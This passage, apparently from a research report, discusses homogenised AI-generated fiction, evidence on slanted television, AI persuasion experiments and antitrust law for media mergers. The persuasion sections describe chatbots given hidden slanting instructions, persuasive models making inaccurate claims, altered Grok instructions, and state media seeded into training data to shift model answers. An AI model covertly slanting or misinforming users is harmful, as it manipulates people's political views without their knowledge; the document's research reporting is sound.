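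Rettberg and Wigers used one small model and one short prompt, and they closely read the stories for only a few countries. They ask whether their prompt, which named a nationality ("Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story"), helped to cause the pattern. A national label may invite clichés about heritage. But the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected from four developers' models in 2026 were also full of villages, bakers and keepers of old things, even though the prompts named no country. Hamilton and Mimno counted words, not plots, so their results only partly confirm the earlier ones.

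Models can also influence what people write themselves. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to email their boss asking for leave. About half saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for food, and Christmas for festivals.

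Indians who saw AI suggestions took 53% of their text from them, compared with 42% for Americans. They also changed or deleted a suggestion in 63.5% of their tasks, while Americans did so in 59.4%. Despite this editing, the Indians' writing became more like the Americans', and some described Indian food and festivals as an outsider might.

In preliminary tests, GPT-4o made Indian suggestions once the text mentioned something Indian, so ignorance of India was at most part of the problem. The model defaulted to Western examples when the text gave no such cue, and people typing quickly may accept them. But only 36 Indians saw the suggestions, and they could not tell the model what kind they wanted. None of the 2026 studies cited here repeats the experiment with a newer model.

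### Which ideas disappear

An average similarity score doesn't show which ideas have disappeared. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) studied this in *Narrowing the Horizon*, using climate policy instead of fiction. They asked eight families of open models, in 64 wordings, for the best or most promising solution to climate change, and compared versions with and without post-training.

The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times as high in the large post-trained models as in smaller models without post-training. The difference in how often they mentioned it was smaller. For example, if the smaller models mentioned it in 20% of answers, their odds were 0.25. Multiplying by 45 gives odds of about 11, or 92% of answers, which is less than five times as often. Mentions of social and political change and of alternative economic systems became rare. In answers about poverty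 and homelessness, retraining and a universal basic income became more common, while landlord reform became less common.

Some narrowing is reasonable when a question asks for the best solution in one sentence, and renewable energy is a sensible answer. The narrowing is more worrying if millions of people, or the scriptwriters of a hundred climate dramas, start from the same short list. Companies' models also changed between generations, and answers from small, fast models from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, current in early 2026, included nuclear power and carbon pricing more often than answers from the older open models did.

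### Getting variety back

Users can get more variety by changing their requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, on 12 topics. All five increased the spread of the embeddings. Under the most effective ones, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, an increase that could be due to chance. Nobody checked whether the metaphors were good.

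Plots seem harder to vary than metaphors. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier AI stories for a prompt and told them to write something as different as possible. The new stories still resembled other AI stories far more than human ones. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, hardly affected models that had been through preference training.

We would expect this if post-training had made one option much more likely than the others. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models gave the same answer more than 94% of the time on requests whose possible answers should come up equally often. Adding randomness within the permitted range could not close so large a gap.

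As that paper's title suggests, a model may still be able to list the alternatives. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a technique called verbalized sampling that uses this ability. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of one joke, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. A joke with a probability of 0.25 has a real chance of being picked, whereas a model asked for one joke might never tell it.

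Developers can change the training itself. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep rare but good answers in the training data, or reward novelty as well as usefulness. Specialised models may help too. In Peter and colleagues' study, ClimateGPT, a model trained for climate questions, kept more of the original range of solutions than general models did. Asking general models to brainstorm first helped less.

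Human authors can add variety if they bring enough of their own material. Doshi and Hauser's writers composed their own stories, but the stories still became more alike, and the Indian writers' edits did not preserve their style. Both groups were doing short online tasks, and neither experiment tested professionals who discard most of a draft. Rettberg and Wigers think authors can get far more interesting work by developing a story in conversation with a model.

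### Would more AI companies help?

If all developers train their models towards what the average rater likes, another such developer will add little variety. For example, nearly all of the 43 models compared time to a river. The developers are like the three radio stations that all chose comedy because most listeners preferred it.

The similarity among AI-generated stories comes partly from developers' choices. In Peter and colleagues' study, models without post-training gave a wider range of answers, and a developer could also use different raters or stories in post-training. A company could serve people with unusual tastes this way, and adapting an open-weight model would make it cheaper.

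How much new owners could change depends on how much of the sameness comes from shared web data. Li and colleagues' results suggest that post-training accounts for more of it than earlier training does, at least in one family of models. A company that uses the same web data could therefore still produce distinctive stories. But if that data contains too few Norwegian stories, the company might not be able to produce one that Norwegians would recognise.

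The similarity between models also affects how much variety a merger between AI companies would remove. If two developers' models already give the same answers, their merger might reduce variety only slightly at first, though it would remove a company that could later have made its models different. Losing a small developer with a distinctive model could reduce variety more, even if its market share were tiny.

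### How original is human formula?

Much human entertainment follows a formula too. Rettberg and Wigers note that their American AI stories resemble the plots of Hallmark's television films, except that the AI stories contain almost no romance. They cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 Hallmark films, 40% of which had a heroine who returned to her small hometown. Most of the 50 American AI stories followed that pattern, so the model may be more formulaic than Hallmark on this point. A fair comparison would also count the ways Hallmark films resemble each other but AI stories don't.

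The measured gap between AI and human fiction depends heavily on which human stories are used for comparison. Li and colleagues found that AI continuations differed more from the human originals for stories in *The New Yorker* than for those from a free self-publishing site or a writing workshop. About 41% of sentences in the *New Yorker* stories expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity, compared with 23% on the self-publishing site. AI fiction that looks flat beside stories in literary magazines might therefore look fairly normal beside an average soap opera.

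None of these experiments scored soap operas, Hallmark films or any other deliberately formulaic work. Researchers could ask judges to rate how alike the synopses are within each of three groups: 50 of Hallmark films, 50 of small-town romances written by AI and 50 of literary novels, all of the same length. If the Hallmark films were as alike as the AI stories, using AI to write more of them would reduce variety only a little, but using the same model for work that novelists would otherwise have written could reduce it a great deal. Viewers who tire of Hallmark's formula can also change channels, whereas a model that several channels share could bring the same plot to all of them.

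## Whether owners and AI developers can change political opinions

TV channels that share an AI model may end up with the same plot by accident, but an owner or AI company could also slant what people see on purpose. This would change political opinions only if the slant persuaded people and competitors didn't counteract it. Researchers know most about the effects of slant from television, because they can compare places that got a channel early with places that got it late.

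### Fox News reaches some towns before others

Rupert Murdoch launched the conservative Fox News Channel in October 1996. Cable companies had room for a limited number of channels and negotiated with Fox at different times, so neighbouring towns often got it years apart. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) used these differences to compare 9,256 towns. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox News than in similar towns that didn't.

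The towns with Fox had not been moving towards the Republicans between 1988 and 1996, so the channel probably didn't just expand where the party was already gaining. Republicans also gained about 0.7 percentage points in Senate races, most of which Fox did not cover. This suggests that viewers became more conservative in general, not just more favorable to George W. Bush. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate the national effect at about 200,000 votes. Bush won Florida, which decided the election, by a few hundred votes.

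A shift of half a percentage point in the vote can mean that a channel persuaded many of the viewers who didn't already support its side. Suppose Fox gains 100 viewers in a town of 1,000 voters, and half of those viewers already vote Republican. If it persuades 10% of the other 50, five votes change, or 0.5% of the total. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox persuaded between 3% and 28% of its non-Republican viewers. The range is wide mainly because the estimate depends on how much someone has to watch to count as a viewer.

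*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found that nearly 40% of the towns the original study counted as not having Fox actually had it. With better data, the original method gives an effect of 0.26 to 0.36 percentage points.

A few years later, almost every cable system carried Fox, so Martin and Yurukoglu needed a new method and used Fox's channel number. People watch a channel more if it is number 25 than if it is number 65, and Fox's number in each place depended largely on which slots were free when the local company added it. Lowering the number by one standard deviation led people to watch Fox for about 2.5 more minutes a week. Among people who watched more for this reason, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 percentage points. Satellite subscribers, who all had the same national line-up, did not watch more Fox in places where its cable number was lower, so local tastes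 don't easily explain the result.

Martin and Yurukoglu then used a model of viewing and voting to estimate what would have happened if no cable company had carried Fox. The Republican vote share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. Fox's audience roughly doubled over those years, and its content moved further to the right.

The later estimates are much less certain than the first. People watched Fox for an average of about 60 minutes a week. If every 2.5 minutes added 0.3 points, an hour would add 24 × 0.3 = 7.2 points. The model is more sophisticated than this, but it also extrapolates from small differences in viewing to the effect of removing a whole channel.

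### Do competitors cancel out a slanted channel?

DellaVigna and Kaplan found a smaller Fox effect in towns with more cable channels, which fits the idea that competition limits an owner's influence. But a rival with the opposite slant did little to offset Fox. MSNBC began moving to the left around 2006, and Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that this reduced the Republican vote share in 2008 by only 0.09 percentage points. MSNBC had far fewer viewers than Fox and was still not very far to the left of CNN.

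Competing channels may also polarise viewers. Martin and Yurukoglu simulated 10,000 people who preferred news they agreed with and gradually adopted the views of the channels they watched. Over ten years, a standard measure of polarisation rose by about 2.5%, which is small but similar to the change in American public opinion over a decade. When the simulated viewers had no preference for like-minded news, they did not polarise, but their opinions moved to the right overall because Fox was further from the centre than its rivals.

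Martin and Yurukoglu compared the version of each channel whose slant would most help Republicans with the version whose slant would most help Democrats, to see what common ownership might add. The table shows the percentage-point difference in the Republican vote between the two versions.

| Channels whose slant changes | 2000 | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 3.2 | 14.6 | 18.6 |
| Fox News | 1.3 | 9.6 | 15.7 |
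| MSNBC | 0.8 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| All three, under one owner | 4.7 | 21.2 | 28.9 |

These are worst cases because they apply to an owner who cares only about votes. No owner has tried anything like this, and a swing of 29 points is far larger than any observed. The order of the channels is more informative than the size of the numbers. CNN ranks first partly because it appealed to a broad range of people. Fox had already persuaded most of the people it could, and moving further right would have lost it more influence among liberals who stopped watching than it gained among viewers who stayed.

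By this reasoning, a politically motivated buyer should prefer a channel with a mixed audience, such as CNN, to one whose viewers already agree with him. He would probably lose viewers if he slanted it toward his own politics. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that all three channels would have had their largest audiences near the political centre, and that Fox could have gained 35 minutes of weekly viewing per person in 2008 by moving there. They do not conclude that Murdoch gave up profits for politics, because cable companies may pay more for a distinctive channel.

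### Entertainment without a political message

Silvio Berlusconi's television channels seem to have won him votes before they carried any news. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018) studied the early years of his network, Mediaset, which reached about half of Italians in 1985. Films and light entertainment filled 90% of its airtime, while the public broadcaster, RAI, gave more than half of its airtime to news and education. Mediaset introduced newscasts only in 1991, by which time nearly everyone in Italy could receive it.

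Hills and other obstacles weakened Mediaset's signal in some towns more than in others, so Durante and colleagues could compare similar towns that got good reception early and late. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party's vote share was about one percentage point higher in the towns with early reception. The difference came from only a few extra years of Mediaset, but it lasted for five elections, until 2008. It was close to ten points among people who first received the channels before the age of 10 or after 55.

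The older viewers became attached to Mediaset and later watched its news, which favoured Berlusconi. The children did worse on literacy and numeracy tests as adults and took less interest in politics. Berlusconi's party was especially popular with less educated and less politically engaged voters, and he spoke in simpler language than other politicians. In 2013 the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with a different ideology, won more votes in the towns with early reception. Early exposure to Mediaset may therefore have made people more open to populists in general.

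Berlusconi said that until 1992 or 1993 he had no intention of entering politics, so he probably did not choose the programmes to win votes. Another owner who broadcast the same shows might have had the same effect on children. The effect on older people depended more on ownership, because Berlusconi owned both the entertainment they had come to love and the news they watched afterwards. An app that attracts people with AI-generated dramas could add news in the same way.

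Brazilian soap operas, called novelas, affected how many children people had. Brazil's fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, without any government policy to reduce it. One network, Rede Globo, had a near monopoly on producing novelas, and the families in them were unusually small. In 115 novelas broadcast between 1965 and 1999, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and 21% had only one.

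*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) compared births across 3,475 areas as Globo's signal spread. Globo's arrival reduced a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about 6%, roughly as much as two more years of schooling. The effect was stronger among poorer women and those over 25. Births started to fall only after Globo arrived, which makes it less likely that the network expanded into areas where families were already shrinking.

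The novelas themselves, not just television, seem to have contributed to the fall in births. The arrival of SBT, a rival network that showed Mexican and American programmes, had no significant effect on births. Parents who could receive Globo were more likely to name their children after characters in that year's novelas. The fall in births was also larger among women close in age to the main female characters.

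A novela could lead viewers to have fewer children without an explicit message to do so. Its viewers spent months watching attractive characters in small families, which presumably made such families seem normal. Entertainment also reaches people who avoid the news. Durante and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which Americans spent 47% of their viewing time on entertainment and 18% on news.

The Brazilian case concerns decisions about having children rather than votes, and it also suggests that controlling a network does not guarantee control over its effects. The military government had favoured Globo to unify the country and wanted more people in remote border regions. But several novela writers opposed the regime and used their plots to spread ideas about freedom and women's independence. An owner who generated scripts with AI would not need such writers, but the scripts could still influence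 viewers in unplanned ways, for example if the model repeatedly produced the same kind of family.

### How companies and governments steer AI models

An AI developer can change its model's politics by editing the standing instructions, changing the post-training, or choosing different training data. Edits to instructions are the easiest to document, and the best-known examples involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction.

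In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission, and it began publishing them. That July, the published instructions told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting praise of Hitler, and xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction.

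These episodes show how quickly a company can change a popular chatbot's answers. People noticed them because the results were so crude. A small change in which sources a model relies on might never attract attention, so the known cases are probably a poor guide to how often companies try this.

Models from different companies also differ politically in cases where no leaked instruction explains the difference. Buyl and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, asked models from several regions to describe political figures in several languages. The models' moral judgements of those figures differed between regions, between American developers, and between languages within the same model. Such differences don't show whether a company intended them or failed to notice them.

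A government can influence a model by filling the web with its own material, without contacting the company that develops it. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues found news scripted by the Chinese state in common training data. When they trained an open model on more of it, the model's answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. Commercial models' answers were also more favourable in Chinese than in English, which fits Carragher and Carley's finding that questions in Chinese draw more citations to Chinese state-controlled outlets.

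Governments also put direct pressure on developers. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, a July 2025 order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

The American order is much narrower than the Chinese rule because it covers only what the government buys, not what companies may offer everyone else. A government also has good reason to want an accurate model for its own work. But the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of models, so an administration with strong views on the subject is helping to define neutrality. A developer that doesn't want to maintain a separate version for the government might also change its model for everyone.

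### What a chatbot can do in nine minutes

A model that argues with people can respond to each person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how persuasive such conversations are. In the study, 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a statement out of 100 before and after. The models' persuasive effect averaged 9.4 points across the versions tested. A conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Among participants contacted again a month later, 36 to 42% of the effect remained.

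Models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of facts and evidence. Telling a model to do this was 27% more effective than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the person, which many people worry about, added less than half a point on average.

Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. But the falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. A company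 could therefore probably persuade people just as well with a one-sided selection of facts, which would be much harder to object to.

The large AI companies are unlikely to remain the only ones with chatbots that can change political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose among at least 12 replies that a small open model wrote at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as that of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. By contrast, training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. But small developers lack the hundreds of millions of people who already talk to the large companies' chatbots.

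Voters are harder to move on candidates they already know well. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. On a 0–100 scale, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris after talking to a chatbot that favoured her, and Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump after talking to one that favoured him. The shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. These shifts were in how people rated the candidates, and most would not have changed a vote.

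Even so, *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* (Petrova, 2025) reports that chatbots often change people's views more than traditional methods such as television advertisements do. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. A developer could therefore give its models the same instructions for both sides and still misinform one side's supporters more.

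### Against champion debaters

Newer models can be more persuasive than elite human debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare for topics they had chosen themselves. The debaters shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

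AI's advantage came from how much it could write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made AI write short replies at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A chatbot's main benefit to an owner is therefore speed and unlimited volume rather than exceptional skill, and the owner doesn't have to rely on writers who might refuse the job.

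AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults, using petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

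The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that gained the most signatures. Providing facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. Most of the additional signatures came from people who already supported the cause. A company that wanted to affect an election might therefore have more influence by encouraging one side's supporters to vote than by persuading the other side's supporters to switch, and a test that measured only opinions would not detect this effect.

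All of these experiments paid people to take part. Someone who has agreed to discuss a policy with a chatbot will read several long replies about it, unlike someone who wants a recipe. Nature Asia (2025) also notes that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is unclear.

### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot to study what happens when people use one for everyday tasks. They gave 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version with hidden instructions about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Whenever the subject came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the person's existing view. The others used an ordinary version, and some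 of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by about 21 percentage points in the intended direction, and the hidden arguments by about one point, which could easily be chance.

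Much of the difference arose because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of those using the slanted version had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's version, and the share reached 60% by the end. Even so, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of that group's conversations.

Missed opportunities do not explain the whole gap. The hidden instructions increased the share of people who encountered at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. If the entire effect came from those people, it would have been:

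0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention of a policy in an answer about household budgets is much less persuasive than a discussion devoted to it. The hidden arguments averaged around 54 words in the conversations where they appeared, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the hidden arguments encountered them more often but were no more persuaded.

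In a separate test, both models behind the chatbot, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, changed people's minds about basic income when the conversation was openly about it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) had earlier found Claude Sonnet models more persuasive than those from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

Users given the slanted version were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. A company whose chatbot argued harder would presumably persuade more people but also annoy more of them. Participants did not use the slanted version less, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week.

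Opinions on basic income should have been easy to change, since many Americans probably have no firm view of it and it is relevant to jobs, money and AI. But Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade. A company that controls a model's training could do more, and for years. It could also slant the model's choice of sources across many subjects instead of arguing about one.

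### Are political conversations too rare to matter?

Few people talk to chatbots about elections. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01%, or 25 conversations, the user asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for 5.75%.

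But a rare kind of conversation can still reach many people. Suppose someone has 100 conversations before an election, each with a 0.51% chance of being about it. The chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0051)^100 ≈ 40%

The real figure is probably lower, because most of these conversations are with a few politically interested people, who are usually the hardest to persuade. It could rise as more people get their news from AI answers.

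Small effects also add up when a company has a large share of the audience. If 40% of voters used one chatbot and its slant changed one vote in a hundred among them, the national result would move by 0.4 points, similar to the estimated effect of Fox News in 2000. A shift that size would decide only a very close election. If there were five equally popular chatbots, the same slant in one would reach fewer people, and the others might lean the other way or not at all.

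Competition between AI developers would protect best against slanted answers if people compared chatbots' answers. A viewer who switches from Fox to MSNBC notices the difference at once, but someone who asks only one chatbot has nothing to compare its answer with. Rival models often give similar answers to the same question, so a deliberately slanted one might stand out to anyone who tried several.

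### Films, songs and games

Nobody appears to have measured the political effect of AI-generated films, songs or games across a whole market. The chatbot experiments are a poor substitute, because they test arguments about a particular policy or candidate and measure changes over minutes or weeks. An eight-week experiment would probably have missed the effects of Mediaset on Italian children, who could not vote until years later, and of novelas on Brazilian women, who watched them for months at a time.

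Researchers could look for similar effects from AI-generated microdramas, starting with the families, jobs and officials that recur in them. Television transmitters reached some towns years before others, but an app can reach a whole country on the same day and show each person something different. To compare people who saw different stories, researchers would therefore need the app's records or the owner's agreement to randomize its recommendations.

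## What competition law can do about media and AI mergers

Regulators have to judge a merger before anyone can measure what the new owner does. In the United States they mainly apply section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids a purchase whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The act doesn't specify whether losing an independent newsroom or studio is a harm in itself, or only if customers pay more or get less as a result.

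### Should merger law protect viewpoints?

American courts and regulators mostly look at price, quality and output. Lockyer, a former attorney general of California, defends this approach in the opinion piece *Paramount-Warner Bros. Should Be Reviewed*. He shares the worry about plutocrats dominating the media, but wants merger enforcement to stay out of "political disagreements over content or viewpoint".

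The best argument for his position is the CBS case. When David Ellison's company Skydance bought Paramount, CBS's owner, in 2025, it needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which applies a broad "public interest" test. Paramount promised regulators an ombudsman for CBS News and appointed Kenneth Weinstein, who used to run a conservative think tank. Because the test lets officials consider viewpoints, they gained a say in how a news organisation handles complaints of bias. In Besley and Prat's model of media capture, politicians can win over owners more easily when rewards are easy to deliver, and approving a merger takes a politician very little effort.

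People who want the law to protect diverse viewpoints can cite a 1945 Supreme Court ruling against the Associated Press. The Court ruled that the news service broke antitrust law by letting members keep local competitors from joining, and Justice Hugo Black wrote that the First Amendment assumes the public needs "the widest possible dissemination of information from diverse and antagonistic sources". In *State Attorneys General Sue to Stop Paramount Skydance's Corrupt Takeover*, the campaign group Free Press makes a similar case against Paramount's 2026 purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, arguing that any merger of that size makes entertainment less diverse and journalists less able to hold powerful people to account.

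A compromise is to treat variety as a kind of quality. If viewers value having two different news channels, a merger that makes the channels alike gives them a worse product, and ordinary merger law can take that into account. But this protects only the differences that would make viewers switch channels if they were lost. When Sinclair moved national coverage at its newly acquired stations to the right, their audiences hardly changed, so a test based on viewers' reactions would probably have missed the shift.

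A buyer's behavior is also hard to predict. Sinclair and Nexstar had opposite effects on local coverage. A regulator trying to protect viewpoints case by case would have to judge each buyer's politics, and a government with a stake in the coverage is badly placed to do that. The Trump administration, for example, barred CNN from the White House over reporting the president disliked.

Baker would limit how much anyone may own, whatever their politics. The United States has tried this in broadcasting, and has also tried separating the companies that make films and programmes from those that show them.

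### Studios without cinemas, networks without reruns

In the 1940s, five Hollywood studios controlled most of the cinemas where new films opened in large American cities. They fixed ticket prices and practised "block booking", letting a cinema have a popular film only if it took others as well. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948). Over the next few years, the studios separated from their cinemas under court orders and consent decrees, which are settlements that a court can enforce.

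Justice William Douglas wrote that United States v. Paramount Pictures (1948) was about which cinemas got the profitable first run of a film, not what the public would see, because every film would reach some cinema eventually. Any gain in variety was a by-product, though people often remember the case as a victory for variety.

A federal judge ended the Paramount decrees in August 2020 at the Justice Department's request, with a two-year transition for block booking. The department argued that multiplexes and streaming had transformed the business and that the old conspiracy was unlikely to return. Disney, by then the largest studio, had never been bound by the decrees. A studio that buys cinemas today must still obey general antitrust law, but anyone challenging the purchase has to prove a new case.

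ByteDance resembles the old Hollywood studios that owned theaters, since it owns both the Seedance video models and TikTok. The 1948 Paramount ruling would be of limited use against it, because the Court condemned the studios for conspiring with each other, and a company can build both businesses itself without conspiring.

From 1970, the FCC imposed a similar separation on television by barring the three big networks from owning a share of the programmes they bought from outside producers and from selling the reruns to other stations. The profits lay in reruns, so the rules were meant to strengthen producers.

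The rules also made small producers bear more risk. Suppose a series costs $10 million to make, a network pays $8 million to show it, and one series in five earns another $15 million from reruns. The producer makes $1 million on average, but a company with only one series has an 80% chance of losing $2 million. Without the rules, it could sell the rerun rights to the network in advance for $2.5 million and be sure of a $500,000 profit. A big studio with ten series can afford to wait for the hits. When a federal appeals court threw out a revised version of the rules in 1992, Judge Richard Posner observed that there were about 40% fewer producers of prime-time programmes than two decades earlier.

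But independent producers did worse after the repeal. The FCC dropped most of the rules in 1993 and the rest expired in 1995, the year Disney agreed to buy ABC. By the Writers Guild's count, the four big networks owned all or part of more than three-quarters of their new prime-time series in 2002, compared with a small minority around 1990. Once networks could own their programmes, they had good reason to favour them over those of outside producers, or to ask those producers for a share in return for a place in the schedule.

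A similar rule for AI could stop a streaming app from owning the AI-generated dramas it recommends. That would probably help independent makers bargain with the app. It might not help makers who need the app's money to finish a series, but there should be fewer of them than there were in television because production is cheaper.

### Ownership limits for broadcasters

Media ownership is one area where American law openly protects viewpoint diversity, which the FCC cites as one reason for its ownership limits. Since 2004, the law has barred a company from owning television stations that together reach more than 39% of households, counting some stations at half their reach. Until 2017, the FCC also generally prohibited a company from owning both a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same market.

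An appeals court blocked the repeal of the newspaper rule because the FCC had not properly studied how it would affect ownership by women and minorities. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) because the FCC had asked for evidence, received very little, and made a reasonable prediction from what it had. Regulators can therefore loosen ownership limits without showing that viewpoint diversity will survive. By the same reasoning, a future FCC might be able to tighten them with fairly little evidence.

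The limits have since weakened further. In 2025 another appeals court struck down the rule against owning two of a market's four most popular television stations, which Martin and colleagues thought had protected viewers from the effects of mergers. In March 2026 the FCC waived the 39% limit to let Nexstar buy a rival chain, Tegna. But the deal's challengers sued under ordinary antitrust law, and in April a federal court in California sided with them at an early stage of the lawsuit.

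These limits apply to stations that use the public airwaves, not to cable channels such as CNN, streaming services, song generators or chatbots.

### The Justice Department backs Paramount, and 12 states sue

On February 27, 2026, Paramount agreed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery for about $110 billion including debt, after a bidding war with Netflix. (Warner Music, which settled with Suno, is a separate company.) The merger would put CBS News, CNN, HBO, Paramount+ and two of the five major film studios under one owner.

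The Department of Justice closed its eight-month investigation on June 12 with a statement supporting the deal. It reasoned that Paramount and Warner were late entrants to streaming with fewer subscribers than the three largest services, so they would compete better together. It also said that cable television was shrinking and had to compete with streaming services for sport and news, and that companies outside the traditional majors were having cinema hits, such as Amazon MGM's *Project Hail Mary* and A24's *Backrooms*. In the statement, the department did not consider how common ownership of CNN and CBS News might affect viewpoints.

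Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, accused the Justice Department of "just picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bonta Calls DOJ’s Statement on Paramount Deal ‘Shameless’* (2026). He pointed to the Ellison family's closeness to Donald Trump. On July 13, he and 11 other attorneys general sued.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges harm in three markets. Courts presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. The merger far exceeded this threshold in all three markets, according to the states' figures. The last two columns of the table convert the index into the equivalent number of equal-sized companies.

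| American market | Index before | Index after | Effective companies before | Effective companies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films opening in at least 600 cinemas | 1,715 | 2,074 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Films opening in at least 3,000 cinemas | 1,982 | 2,427 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Basic cable channels | 1,686 | 2,007 | 5.9 | 5.0 |

Both sides cited Disney's 2019 purchase of 20th Century Fox as evidence. Disney and Fox together distributed 112 wide-release films from 2015 to 2018 but only 54 from 2022 to 2025, a fall of 52%. Other major distributors' output fell by 13%. If Disney and Fox had cut back only as much as the others, they would have released about 97 films, so the merger may have reduced cinema releases by around 43 films over four years.

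The Justice Department blamed the pandemic and said that Disney had increased its total spending on cinema and streaming content. The pandemic is a weak explanation because it hit the other distributors too. Disney had also announced before the pandemic that Fox would make five or six films a year instead of 12 to 17. The streaming argument is stronger, because Disney was building its own service in those years and some of the missing films may have become series. That would still hurt cinemas, but it would not necessarily reduce the number of stories people can watch.

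Paramount's *State Attorneys General Challenge to Proposed Merger Defies Evidence-Based Antitrust Enforcement* (2026) called the lawsuit a distortion of settled law and argued that delay would benefit only Big Tech.

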